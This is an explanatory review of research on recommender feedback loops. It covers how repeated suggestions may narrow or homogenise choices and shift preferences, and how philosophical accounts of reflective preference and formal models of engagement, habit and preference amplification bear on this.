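# How repeated AI suggestions can narrow human choice: models and evidence on recommender feedback loops

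## What a recommender feedback loop is and what it might take away

A recommender is a system that selects or ranks items for a person, such as the films on a streaming homepage or the posts in a social media feed. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to navigation services and AI assistants, which offer a route or an answer in response to a request. People's choices provide the data for training these systems, and the systems' suggestions then influence what people choose. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. The worry is that repeated cycles leave people with less choice than they started with.

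Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe the loop as coevolution, in which humans and algorithms continuously influence each other. They acknowledge that recommendation existed before AI, as when librarians picked out books and friends suggested albums. They argue that AI recommenders differ in degree, because they are now part of every online platform, draw on enough personal data to be highly persuasive, record both suggestions and responses, can retrain with little human oversight, and connect enormous numbers of people and products. The effects can be unintended. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that people could not get out of their driveways. Each suggestion made sense for the driver who received it, but the drivers' choices changed the travel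 times used for the next suggestions.

### One turn of the loop

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that models the steps of the feedback loop separately. It starts from real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm, and runs for 24 simulated months. Each time a simulated listener picks an artist, the probability that the pick comes from the recommender's list of 20 is called the adoption rate. Artists with higher scores on that list are more likely to be picked. Otherwise, the listener chooses independently from a set of artists that is two-fifths general hits, two-fifths personal favourites and one-fifth unfamiliar names.

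The simulation then logs who picked what and when, without a rating or a reason. At the end of the month, the recommender retrains on the log and computes a new score for every pairing of listener and artist. Each listener's 20 highest-scoring artists become their new list, and the next month's picks come partly from that list. If a listener played a lot of folk in March because folk headed the March list, the April model trains on a log that records those plays without showing why they happened.

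A live feed works along similar lines. The social network X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, and X (2026) describes the ranking in its documentation. A model takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them replying, clicking and dwelling on the post. The system then ranks posts by a weighted sum:

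score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Measured behaviour of this kind is called engagement, and it can differ from a person's reflective preference, which is what they would endorse wanting or choosing after consideration. The model uses recent history at each request, so a like can change the next feed without retraining.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, write the loop as two coupled systems, each with an internal state that the other's output can change. Their toy example has a single viewer:

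watch time = video quality × attention span

next attention span = 0.5 × attention span + video quality

While quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality is then cut to 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1. Attention also starts to fall, so watch time keeps declining, through 0.75 towards 0.5. A designer who assumed the viewer doesn't change would expect watch time to stay at 1, and a test that stopped after one step would measure only two-thirds of the fall.

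### What a logged choice records

A click on a recommended song may reflect the person's taste, the song's position at the top of the list, or both. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding. A person's preferences influence the current choice directly, and also indirectly, because past choices determined what the system now recommends. If a model ignores the indirect route, its estimate of the person's taste will include the system's own influence. The problem also affects evaluation, because testing a new algorithm on old logs favours algorithms that resemble the one in use when the logs were made.

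Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, put the matter as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + the recommender's contribution

Only the left-hand side is visible, and they say nobody can recover the true ratings from it without strong assumptions. Knowing which suggestions a person followed and agreed with would more or less require interviewing that person. With five assumptions, they do estimate the true ratings from a single snapshot of the ratings. But the assumptions keep the recommender's effect too small to dominate, which rules out the case that worries people most.

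A platform is better placed to separate the effect of a recommendation from a user's existing taste, because it knows what it recommended. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of choice to data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles, and checked it against an experiment that randomly varied the recommendations. A user who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. They attribute 51.3% of that gap to prior inclination, 6.8% to the lift a recommendation would give with any user, and 41.9% to aiming recommendations at people on whom they have an unusually large effect. So about half the gap would exist without the recommendation. Even that half may not be pure taste, because the model infers inclination from viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped shape.

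Platform logs are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an internal audit of a news platform, used 95,143 logged recommendations. The logs show which articles the system listed for a reader on a given day, but not whether the reader scrolled far enough to see them. Readers also reached articles through search, notifications and category tabs. Outside researchers usually have even less data. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the typical dataset includes people's choices, but not the suggestions that came before them or how often the platform retrained its recommender.

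AI assistants raise a similar difficulty. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns people's beliefs from data and repeats them in conversation, and that people take the repetition for independent confirmation, in effect counting their own opinion twice. Feeds adapt to each user separately, whereas today's assistants learn mostly from all users together, so Qiu and colleagues expect any loss of variety to affect users as a group.

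### Four things a person might lose

The complaint that recommenders reduce choice can mean several things. Narrowing means that one person's choices become less varied over time. Homogenisation means that different people's choices become more similar. Preference drift means that what the system shows a person changes what they want. People can also lose the ability to steer the system, meaning to change what they see by changing what they do. The technical name for this ability, when applied to a particular item, is reachability. An item is reachable if something the person does can bring it into their recommendations.

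Suppose one listener starts with jazz and folk, and another with rap and metal. After a year of suggestions, both play only pop, rock and soul. Each now hears three genres instead of two, so neither one's range has narrowed. But together they hear three genres, down from four, and they both listen to the same ones.

The Jaccard index measures the second change by dividing the number of items two people share by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Before the year of suggestions, the listeners share none of four genres, so the index is 0/4 = 0. Afterwards they share three of three, so it is 3/3 = 1. For a whole population, Barlacchi and colleagues average the index over every pair of users. The index doesn't account for amounts, so one pop song counts as much as a thousand.

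Amounts are the business of the Gini coefficient, a measure of unequal distribution that runs from 0 (even) towards 1 (concentrated on a few items). For a person who has consumed d different items, with wᵢ the number of times for item i and w̄ the average, it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 d² w̄)

A listener who plays jazz ten times and folk ten times scores 0. If the split is 18 to 2, the differences sum to 32, the divisor is 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, and the coefficient is 0.4. Barlacchi and colleagues compute the individual coefficient only over items the person has consumed, so someone who plays ten genres equally and someone who plays only jazz both score 0. A higher score means more uneven consumption, but not necessarily fewer items. Their population-wide coefficient covers the full catalogue, including items nobody picked.

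The table shows how all of this applies to the two listeners if both play the same number of songs, split them evenly between genres, and choose from a catalogue of only the seven genres in the example.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Genres each listener hears | 2 | 3 |
| Genres the pair hears | 4 | 3 |
| Jaccard index of the pair | 0 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient of each listener | 0 | 0 |
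| Gini coefficient of the pair, whole catalogue | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Some researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for this pattern, in which individuals consume more widely while the population consumes less widely. It can arise without any change in what people want. Both listeners may like the same music as before and play pop because it is at the top of the list. Chaney and colleagues simulated a similar situation with every user's preferences held fixed, and found that users' behaviour still grew more alike. The listeners may also still be able to influence their recommendations, if playing a little jazz or rap would bring it back into their lists.

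A person's choices can also narrow without becoming more like other people's. Suppose one listener goes from jazz, folk and blues to jazz only, and another from rap, metal and punk to rap only. The overlap between their genres, measured by the Jaccard index, is 0 before and after. Each may have preferred the remaining genre all along and still be free to play the others at any time. Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Last.fm simulations, where the average listener's plays became more uneven over the 24 months while the overlap between listeners fell slightly.

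Preference drift can replace what a person wants without changing either measure. Suppose a listener wants jazz and folk, and after months of exposure wants techno and country instead. They still hear two genres, and if nobody nearby listens to techno or country, their overlap with other people has not risen.

Loss of steering is the hardest of the four to find in a log, since a person's choices and wants can stay the same while the controls stop working. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking items as "Not interested", and some found that the platform did not respond effectively or immediately. One suspected that the system needed consistent feedback before it would adjust. Choices could also narrow while the controls work fully. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) gave some news readers a slider for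 the number of articles on each topic, and a reader with such sliders could turn down every topic but one. Whether that is a loss depends on what the reader would say about it on reflection.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Public debate mostly uses two other terms, filter bubble and echo chamber. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines both narrowly. A filter bubble means only that the recommender selects limited content to show. An echo chamber means that repeated exposure to an item or category reinforces a person's interest in it, upwards or downwards. Because a filter bubble in this sense describes only what the system shows, someone with settled tastes could spend years in one and still want the same things. Conversely, a recommender that picks at random creates no filter bubble, but in the paper's model random picks still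 drive interests to extremes, though quite slowly, if repeated exposure reinforces those interests.

Other authors define filter bubbles differently. Pappalardo and colleagues, who sorted 144 articles by method and outcome, define a filter bubble as the conformity of items with a person's own preferences or beliefs, and reserve echo chamber for reinforcement within a group. They also note that writers on social media often use the terms interchangeably. A jazz lover whose feed is full of endlessly varied jazz is in a filter bubble by their definition, whereas the definition used by Jiang and colleagues depends on how little of the catalogue gets through. Two studies can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a platform creates filter bubbles.

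The direct remedy for limited selection is exploration, which means showing items other than those the system currently predicts the person will like best. Some of those items won't appeal to the person, which lowers engagement, but the platform learns from the responses. A system that never offers folk music cannot learn from clicks that a listener would enjoy it.

### How researchers can study the loop

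A theorem shows what follows from stated assumptions about people and systems, but not whether real people fit those assumptions. Simulation lets researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the adoption rate, and rerun years of the loop from the same starting point, though Pedreschi and colleagues warn that the choice of parameters can rule out unexpected results in advance. Platform data show what real people did, sometimes millions of them, but seldom whether the recommender caused it. An experiment that gives different recommendations to randomly chosen groups can establish cause, at least for the people and period it covers.

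The feedback loop also makes experiments on live platforms harder to interpret. In an ordinary A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a system, clicks from both groups usually train both algorithms. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They looked for it in a large test that assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other, where the new algorithm boosted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose content overlapped more with the treated countries also engaged more with the boosted content, which suggests that the new algorithm had affected them through the shared training data. Separating the training data reduces this effect but leaves each algorithm with less to learn from, and *Choosing the Better Bandit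 Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes full separation as often infeasible. A test with shared data can still show that different recommendations change what people click this month, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen if everyone had the new algorithm for years.

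## First-order desires and reflective preferences

Suppose Maya opens a video app at ten in the evening, planning to watch for fifteen minutes, and is still watching at midnight. She wants to watch each video when it comes up, but she also wishes she didn't want to. The platform records her two hours of watch time but not that wish. Whether the recommender gave Maya what she wanted depends on which of these two desires counts, a question philosophers were debating decades before recommender feeds existed.

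### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) called a desire to do or not do something a first-order desire. Maya's desire to watch another video is an example. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires, but that only humans seem able to evaluate their desires.

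People usually have several first-order desires at once, and Frankfurt reserved the word "will" for the one that moves a person to act. At midnight Maya wants to watch and also wants to sleep, and her will is the desire to watch. If she wants the desire to sleep to move her instead, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, but does not want to act on it.

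Frankfurt's main illustration compares two addicts who both always end up taking the drug. One hates the addiction and fights it every time. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire they act on. A wanton may reason very well about how to get the drug but never asks whether to act on the desire for it. Records of the two addicts' behavior could be identical. Maya's log could likewise match that of a viewer who has never considered whether to act on the desire to keep watching, or of one who is glad to watch until midnight.

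The economist Amartya Sen offered a finer-grained version in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's choices, interests and moral views, and proposed that people can also rank the rankings themselves. Maya's behaviour tonight suggests that she ranks clips first, then a documentary, then sleep. She would rather rank the documentary first, then sleep, then clips, and would most like to rank sleep first. Ranking these rankings lets her count a switch from clips to a documentary as progress, even if she is still awake at midnight and total watch time shows no change.

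### Why a higher desire should count for more

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are just desires. Adding them to a conflict adds more competing desires, and being higher-order does not by itself make a desire what the person really wants. A person could be a wanton about second-order desires too. Maya, for example, may have picked up her wish to be an early sleeper from a colleague who constantly talks about sleep, and she may not care much whether that wish prevails. If the wish needs a third-order desire to support it, that desire will need a fourth-order one, and so on.

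In his 1971 article, Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires, after which no further question about higher orders remains. Watson found this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go on. If the commitment itself ends the regress, then the levels of desire are unnecessary, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action rather than to a desire.

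Watson's alternative separates valuing from desiring. A person's values are the aims and principles that they would say make for a good life, when calm and not deceiving themselves. Their motivational system is whatever moves them to act. A person acts freely to the extent that their values and motivational system agree. On this account, Maya does have a second-order volition, since she wants her desire for sleep to win, but it is a by-product of her judgement that sleep is the better use of the night.

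This is the more natural account of how people choose on most evenings, since they ask what is worth doing more often than which of their desires they would like to have. However, it does little to help anyone infer values from a log of those choices. Watson pointed out that the difference between valuing and desiring depends on the source of a want rather than its object, since someone can want to eat out of hunger or to stay well nourished. Watson conceded that the distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, because valuing something also means being disposed to pursue it.

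Frankfurt later put more weight on which higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly, an emphasis that Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, trace to a 1987 article. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, noticed that the topic had shifted from whether a desire is sufficiently a person's own for others to judge them by it to an ideal of psychic health. The philosopher Michael Bratman looked instead to long-running plans and policies, which have authority because they hold a person's life together over time. Frankfurt's and Bratman's replies both in effect grant Watson's point that being higher-order does not by itself give a desire authority. They also agree with Watson about Maya, provided that her judgement against late-night watching is settled, lasting and her own, though the last condition is the hard one to establish.

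### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Watson saw that values can be hard to identify. A strong desire may influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so that Maya sincerely calls the clips worthwhile at midnight but regrets watching them the next morning. Upbringing can also leave people with attitudes, such as an aversion to all divorce, that they express as value judgements but no longer see any justification for.

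Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, raised a problem that calm reflection doesn't solve. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to what they can get. Satisfying wants is then a poor guide for policy. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, and if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Elster contrasted the fox, whose wants change without its awareness, with people who deliberately train themselves out of a desire, as a Buddhist might.

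A recommender could put a viewer in the fox's position. Suppose Maya used to watch long documentaries, and the system stopped listing them because she finished so few. A year later she says, after real thought, that she isn't a documentary person. Her desires and her considered judgement now agree, so she passes Frankfurt's test and probably Watson's. A careful survey would record her as contented. Yet she formed that judgement while choosing from what the recommender showed her, and she may not know that this influenced her.

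It doesn't follow that her new view is mistaken, since tastes change for all sorts of reasons and she may simply have gone off documentaries. One could tell her how the selection came about, put the documentaries back within easy reach for a few months, and ask again. A view that survived would have a better claim to be hers. But a reflective preference is at best a partly independent standard for judging a recommender, and it gets weaker the longer the recommender has been choosing what the person sees. (Whether a system can gain by changing what people want is a separate matter, which later models address.)

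### A model with two decision processes

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a formal model of the conflict inside a viewer like Maya. They assume a platform that wants to make users happy but can observe only what users do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

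In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each viewer has an impulsive process, system 1, and a deliberate one, system 2. System 2 is closer to Watson's values than to Frankfurt's higher-order desires, because it evaluates activities and has no desires about desires. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They therefore assume an answer to the question Frankfurt and Watson disputed, and they don't address Elster's problem.

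The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate process while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate process still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive process. They call this "moreishness", after the pull of one more potato chip.

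After each item, the viewer's impulsive process responds first. If the item appealed to it, the viewer goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate process takes over, and the viewer leaves if they have had enough. The deliberate process also governs whether the viewer opens the app at all, taking into account the time they expect to lose.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the deliberate process still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then the viewer has had enough, but stays for as long as item after item happens to catch the impulsive process. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding up the phases gives:

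expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected considered value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) makes the session longer in the top line and, multiplied by W, makes it less valuable in the bottom line. If the session's expected value is negative, the person stays away, so its length and value are both zero.

### Two feeds compared

Take two feeds that differ only in moreishness, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

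| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Value per item, v̄ | 2 | 2 |
| Value of other activities, W | 1 | 1 |
| Span, q | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Items watched while still wanting more | 5 | 5 |
| Items watched after having had enough | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected session length | 5.25 | 9 |
| Expected considered value | 4.75 | 1 |

A platform that compared the two feeds would find that Feed B lengthened sessions by 71%. If it assumed that longer sessions meant happier users, it would choose Feed B, and Maya would lose nearly four-fifths of the value she gets from a visit.

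Longer sessions can also be a sign that a feed serves its user well. A third feed with a span of 0.875 and a moreishness of 0.5 would also hold Maya for 9 items, but with a considered value of 7. Average session length can't distinguish this feed from Feed B.

Suppose the platform keeps raising the moreishness of Feed B. At p = 5/6, the average session reaches 10 items and its considered value falls to zero. If moreishness rises any further, Maya deletes the app. Engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, maximising engagement always takes the user to the point where any further increase would make them quit.

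Moreish content isn't always bad for the person, because it is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that value per item rises with moreishness, as v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, and the other numbers stay the same. Considered value then rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that raises moreishness to increase engagement also makes Maya better off. Even without impulsive viewing, engagement can be a misleading measure of value when content takes longer to deliver less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

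The same formulas show when an interruption would help. Kleinberg and colleagues model a suggested break as an item that has little pull or value and leaves the person's interest in the feed intact. If one item in ten is a break with no pull or value, the considered value of Feed B rises from 1 to about 1.9. The same breaks lower Feed A's from 4.75 to about 4.2, because Maya was already mostly in control there and the breaks only waste her time.

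In an extension of the model, the person picks the next item from a menu of previews. If any preview appeals to the impulsive process, the person takes that item at once. Otherwise, they compare the options deliberately. If each preview has a 0.2 chance of appealing in this way, the person deliberates 80% of the time with a menu of one, but only 33% of the time with a menu of five and 11% with a menu of ten. A longer menu does contain better options for when the person deliberates. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the menu length that maximises use tends to be longer than the one that maximises considered value, though they also construct a case where it is shorter.

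The model covers how much a person watches but has no measure of how varied their viewing is. It also assumes that watching doesn't change the person. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, and they note that moreishness covers only part of addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person gets from later consumption. The model also requires the deliberate process to estimate correctly what a visit will be worth, which is a demanding assumption.

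### Inferring considered value from return visits

In the model, people decide deliberately whether to open the app, so their visits are a better signal of value than session length. Long sessions combined with falling numbers of visitors suggest content that hooks people without doing them much good. In another model, from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of activity rises when the value of what they consume exceeds a threshold and falls when it doesn't, while a separate level of interest declines with extended use. But this model doesn't allow for users returning on impulse, so every return looks like evidence of value.

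Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, let both processes bring people back and try to separate them by timing. They assume that the pull of a moreish session fades quickly, whereas a session that was worth having makes a return more likely for longer. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks:

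visit rate now = base rate + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

The sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. On average, a past visit directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through considered value. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁, which is faster than b₂, the rate for considered value. Each person has two hidden profiles, one for what appeals to them on impulse and one for what they value, and a₁ and a₂ depend on how well a session's content matches each profile.

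Suppose the unit of time is a day and the fading rates are 4 and 1, the values used in most of the paper's simulations. One evening Maya gets a feed of celebrity gossip with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1. On another she gets a good cookery course with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each evening triggers half a return visit on average, so counting visits would not distinguish them. But 77% of the returns triggered by the gossip come within twelve hours, compared with 49% for the cookery. With enough visits, a statistician can estimate both profiles from these timings, and the recommender can then rank items by the considered profile alone.

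Agarwal and colleagues prove that only the true profiles fit the pattern of visits, and that maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimation, finds them as the data grow. The proof requires that the two fading rates differ, that the content of a session not depend on when the person visited before, and that the person have seen items varied enough to cover every feature of the content. A live feed that updates after every visit would probably violate the second condition. Because of the third, a recommender that has already narrowed what it shows would have difficulty learning what the person values unless it did some exploration.

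Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who behave as the model assumes. It recovered the profiles well, and ranking by the considered profile achieved the highest value possible in the set-up. Ranking by the sum of the two profiles, their stand-in for engagement, achieved roughly half that value once the profiles conflicted even slightly. But the method needs a great deal of data. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated person, which a real person making ten visits a day would need about 280 years to produce. They suggest that a platform could pool people who behave alike, but pooling blurs the individual differences that the method is meant to find.

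### When people return out of habit

The method fails when the fading rates are equal. In the simulations, the errors in both profiles became very large, because an impulse with lasting effects produces the same pattern of visits as considered value. Habit may work this way. If last month's gossip got Maya to start opening the app every morning while the kettle boils, it has had a slow, lasting effect on her visits, and the method would attribute that effect to what she values. If her visits no longer depend on what she sees, they should count toward the base rate and provide no information about her. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use of this sort.

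The method can also make the opposite error. A person who finds a clear video on fixing a dripping tap may have no reason to come back for weeks, so the method would score the video as worth little. The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one. The claim that the slow effect shows what a person values on reflection is psychological, and Agarwal and colleagues support it with outside evidence that value and long-term retention go together. Return visits are therefore a plausible improvement on clicks for people on average, but weak evidence of what any one person with a strong habit values.

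*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models habit directly. Its simulated users learn both by repeating whatever was rewarded before and by planning ahead, and a single number sets the balance between them. A short visit to social media has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can lead to harmful after-effects. The recommender has one module that earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation, and another that earns a point when the user stays off social media and loses one when use is prolonged.

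The simulations ran each type of user 200 times, for 100,000 steps. With a recommender built only for engagement, most users who found most content addictive settled into compulsive use, while users who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Few of either type ended up combining moderate use with other activities. Adding the restraining module reduced compulsive use, but many users then quit altogether, which no platform would accept for long. Moderate use became more stable when the engagement module learned more slowly, and even more stable when both modules learned from every interaction.

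Compulsive use persisted under the hardest conditions, and all the users were simple simulations. Livella and colleagues also had to define which states in the simulation were healthy and which were harmful, so the restraining module did not need to infer what a user would endorse. A real platform would have to ask people or infer it from their behaviour. Experiments have begun to measure how far clicks diverge from considered preferences.

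## Equations for how one person's interests drift

Jiang and colleagues modeled how a person's interest in an item can change each time the person sees it, and worked out when the changes die away and when they go on without limit. Researchers who design recommenders often assume instead that a person's tastes stay the same while the system learns them.

Interest in an item is a number, positive if the person likes the item and negative if they don't. In the simulations, an S-shaped curve converts interest into the probability of a click, so an interest of 0 means 50%, 0.5 means 62% and 3 means 95%. To study the person separately from the recommender, Jiang and colleagues first imagine a system that shows a single item endlessly. After each showing, interest changes by an amount that depends on its present level and on chance.

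"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" calls a person's interest degenerate when it strays from its starting point without limit. The interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to pass any given distance at some point, even if it later comes back, and strongly degenerate if it is certain to eventually stay beyond any given distance.

Their first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be some level of interest at or above which each showing has a chance of raising interest, and at or below which each showing has a chance of lowering it. (There is also a technical condition that these chances vary smoothly.) The second theorem gives strong degeneracy if three more things are true:

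- No single showing changes interest by more than some fixed amount.
- When interest is high enough, the average change is upwards, by at least some fixed amount.
- When interest is low enough, the average change is downwards, by at least some fixed amount.

The first theorem covers even people with quite stable tastes, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose each showing brings Maya's interest in cookery videos a tenth of the way back to its usual level, and also gives it a random nudge drawn from a bell curve. Her interest is weakly degenerate, because an endless series of nudges will eventually contain a run big enough to push it past any bound. But it would take more than a million showings, on average, for her interest to stray even five standard deviations from its usual level. The second theorem describes interest that keeps moving toward an extreme, but it assumes most of that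 result, because its conditions require strong interest to keep growing on average and strong dislike to keep deepening.

### The linear case

The simplest version leaves out chance:

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

Suppose Maya starts with a weak interest in cooking, 0.1, and the system keeps showing her cooking videos. The table shows how her interest changes for two pairs of values.

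| Showings | k = 0.1, b = 0 | k = −0.1, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 11.74 | 0.50 |

With k = 0.1, each showing adds a tenth of her present interest, so the increases keep growing. After 50 showings, she clicks on cookery videos more than 99.99% of the time. If she had started with a faint dislike of −0.1, she would have ended at −11.74 and almost never clicked. With k = −0.1, each showing closes a tenth of the gap between her interest and 0.5, so her interest settles at 0.5.

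If k is positive, interest grows or falls without limit unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k wherever it starts. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts, which is hard to picture in a person. So for any plausible response, the sign of k decides the outcome. In this equation, the recommender only keeps showing the item. Jiang and colleagues accordingly argue that it can speed up or slow down degeneration, but that the person's own response determines whether degeneration happens.

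The recommender matters more when it can choose among items. In the main simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a system picks five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A click changes interest in an item by δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ, where each item has its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking makes the person like an item more if δ is positive and less if δ is negative, in which case their interest tends to return to the middle. About half the items have a positive δ, and these are the only ones for which the paper's second theorem supports the claim that interest must run to an extreme, though Jiang and colleagues make that claim about every item.

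Even so, four of the five recommenders tested soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest reinforcement, and so did the simulated person's interests. The fifth, which picked items at random, did not. The amount of exploration and the size of the candidate pool affected how fast the interests narrowed. A person can therefore respond to many items in a self-correcting way and still end up with a narrow set of extreme interests, because the ranking favours items that reinforce themselves.

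### A recommender that generalises between items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang and colleagues' theorems have no rule for choosing what to show, and that items in the model are unrelated. After someone enjoys one jazz record, a real recommender will predict that they'll enjoy others.

Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each item and each person with a short list of numbers, called a vector. One number in a song's vector might measure how jazzy it is, and the matching number in the person's vector would measure how much they like jazz. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score, s, which it converts into a predicted probability that the person will like the item. The system is more likely to show items with higher scores, and a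 setting called β determines how strongly it favours them. After each response, the system adjusts the person's vector to make its predictions more accurate.

The person's behaviour differs slightly from the prediction, by an amount that depends on what Kalimeris and colleagues call a drift function, r:

actual probability = predicted probability + γ × α × r(s)

r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the person is swayed, and α is how far the probability can move before it reaches 1 (for a positive score) or 0 (for a negative one). The function r has the same sign as the score. Its magnitude is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for extreme ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions seldom change them much.

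Suppose γ is 0.5 and the system gives a song a score of 0.5. It predicts a 62% chance that the person will like the song, but the actual chance is 79%. The system then raises its prediction to 79%, but by then the actual chance is 85%. When the prediction reaches 85%, the actual chance is 86%. For a song with a score of −0.5, the prediction starts at 38% and the actual chance at 21%, and both fall from there. In both cases, the gap between the predicted and actual chance shrinks with each update but never closes.

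Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the person's vector gets longer at every step, on average over the system's possible picks. The idea of the proof is that each item changes the vector by

c × s × (the item's vector)

where c is always positive. The change is towards an item with a positive score and away from one with a negative score. Either way, it has a component of size proportional to c × s² in the direction in which the vector already points, and a square is never negative. As long as the items between them cover every feature, at least one has a score other than zero, so the vector must grow. The only resting point is a vector of zeros, which describes a person with no preferences at all, and any departure from it starts the growth. The result holds for any γ above zero, so making the person harder to sway would slow the growth without ending it. The proof gives no rate, and Kalimeris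 and colleagues leave that question open.

They then ran simulations with three sets of data. For the first, they invented 100,000 items with 15 features each and ran the loop for 200 rounds. For the other two, they took the 50 people with the most ratings in each of two real datasets, film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo, and ran the loop for 750 rounds. In all three, the person's vector kept growing. The average probability of liking an item rose towards 1 for items with positive scores and fell towards 0 for the rest. Recommendations concentrated on items that closely matched the system's first estimate of the person's taste, especially when β was high. These changes happened faster for people who were more easily swayed.

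In another simulation, 1% of the items were extreme, representing problematic content, and the person already leaned somewhat towards them. The system recommended these items more and more, even when Kalimeris and colleagues reduced them to 0.1% of the catalogue. It first recommended ordinary items that suited the person, and these led it to the extreme ones. Recommendations became less concentrated when the system learned more slowly.

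In the MovieLens and Yahoo simulations, the ratings supply the items' features and each person's starting vector, but the drift function generates every later response, so the simulations don't test the model against real behaviour. *Crank up the volume* (2019) helps to show how much the results depend on that function. It compared the genres in MovieLens users' profiles with the genres that various algorithms recommended to them, without any loop or any change in taste. Across the users, action films made up 67.5% of the combined preference for action and romance. None of the matrix factorisation algorithms significantly raised that share, and two of them significantly lowered it. A single pass can't reveal what happens after 750 rounds, but matrix factorisation on its own evidently doesn't have to exaggerate a preference.

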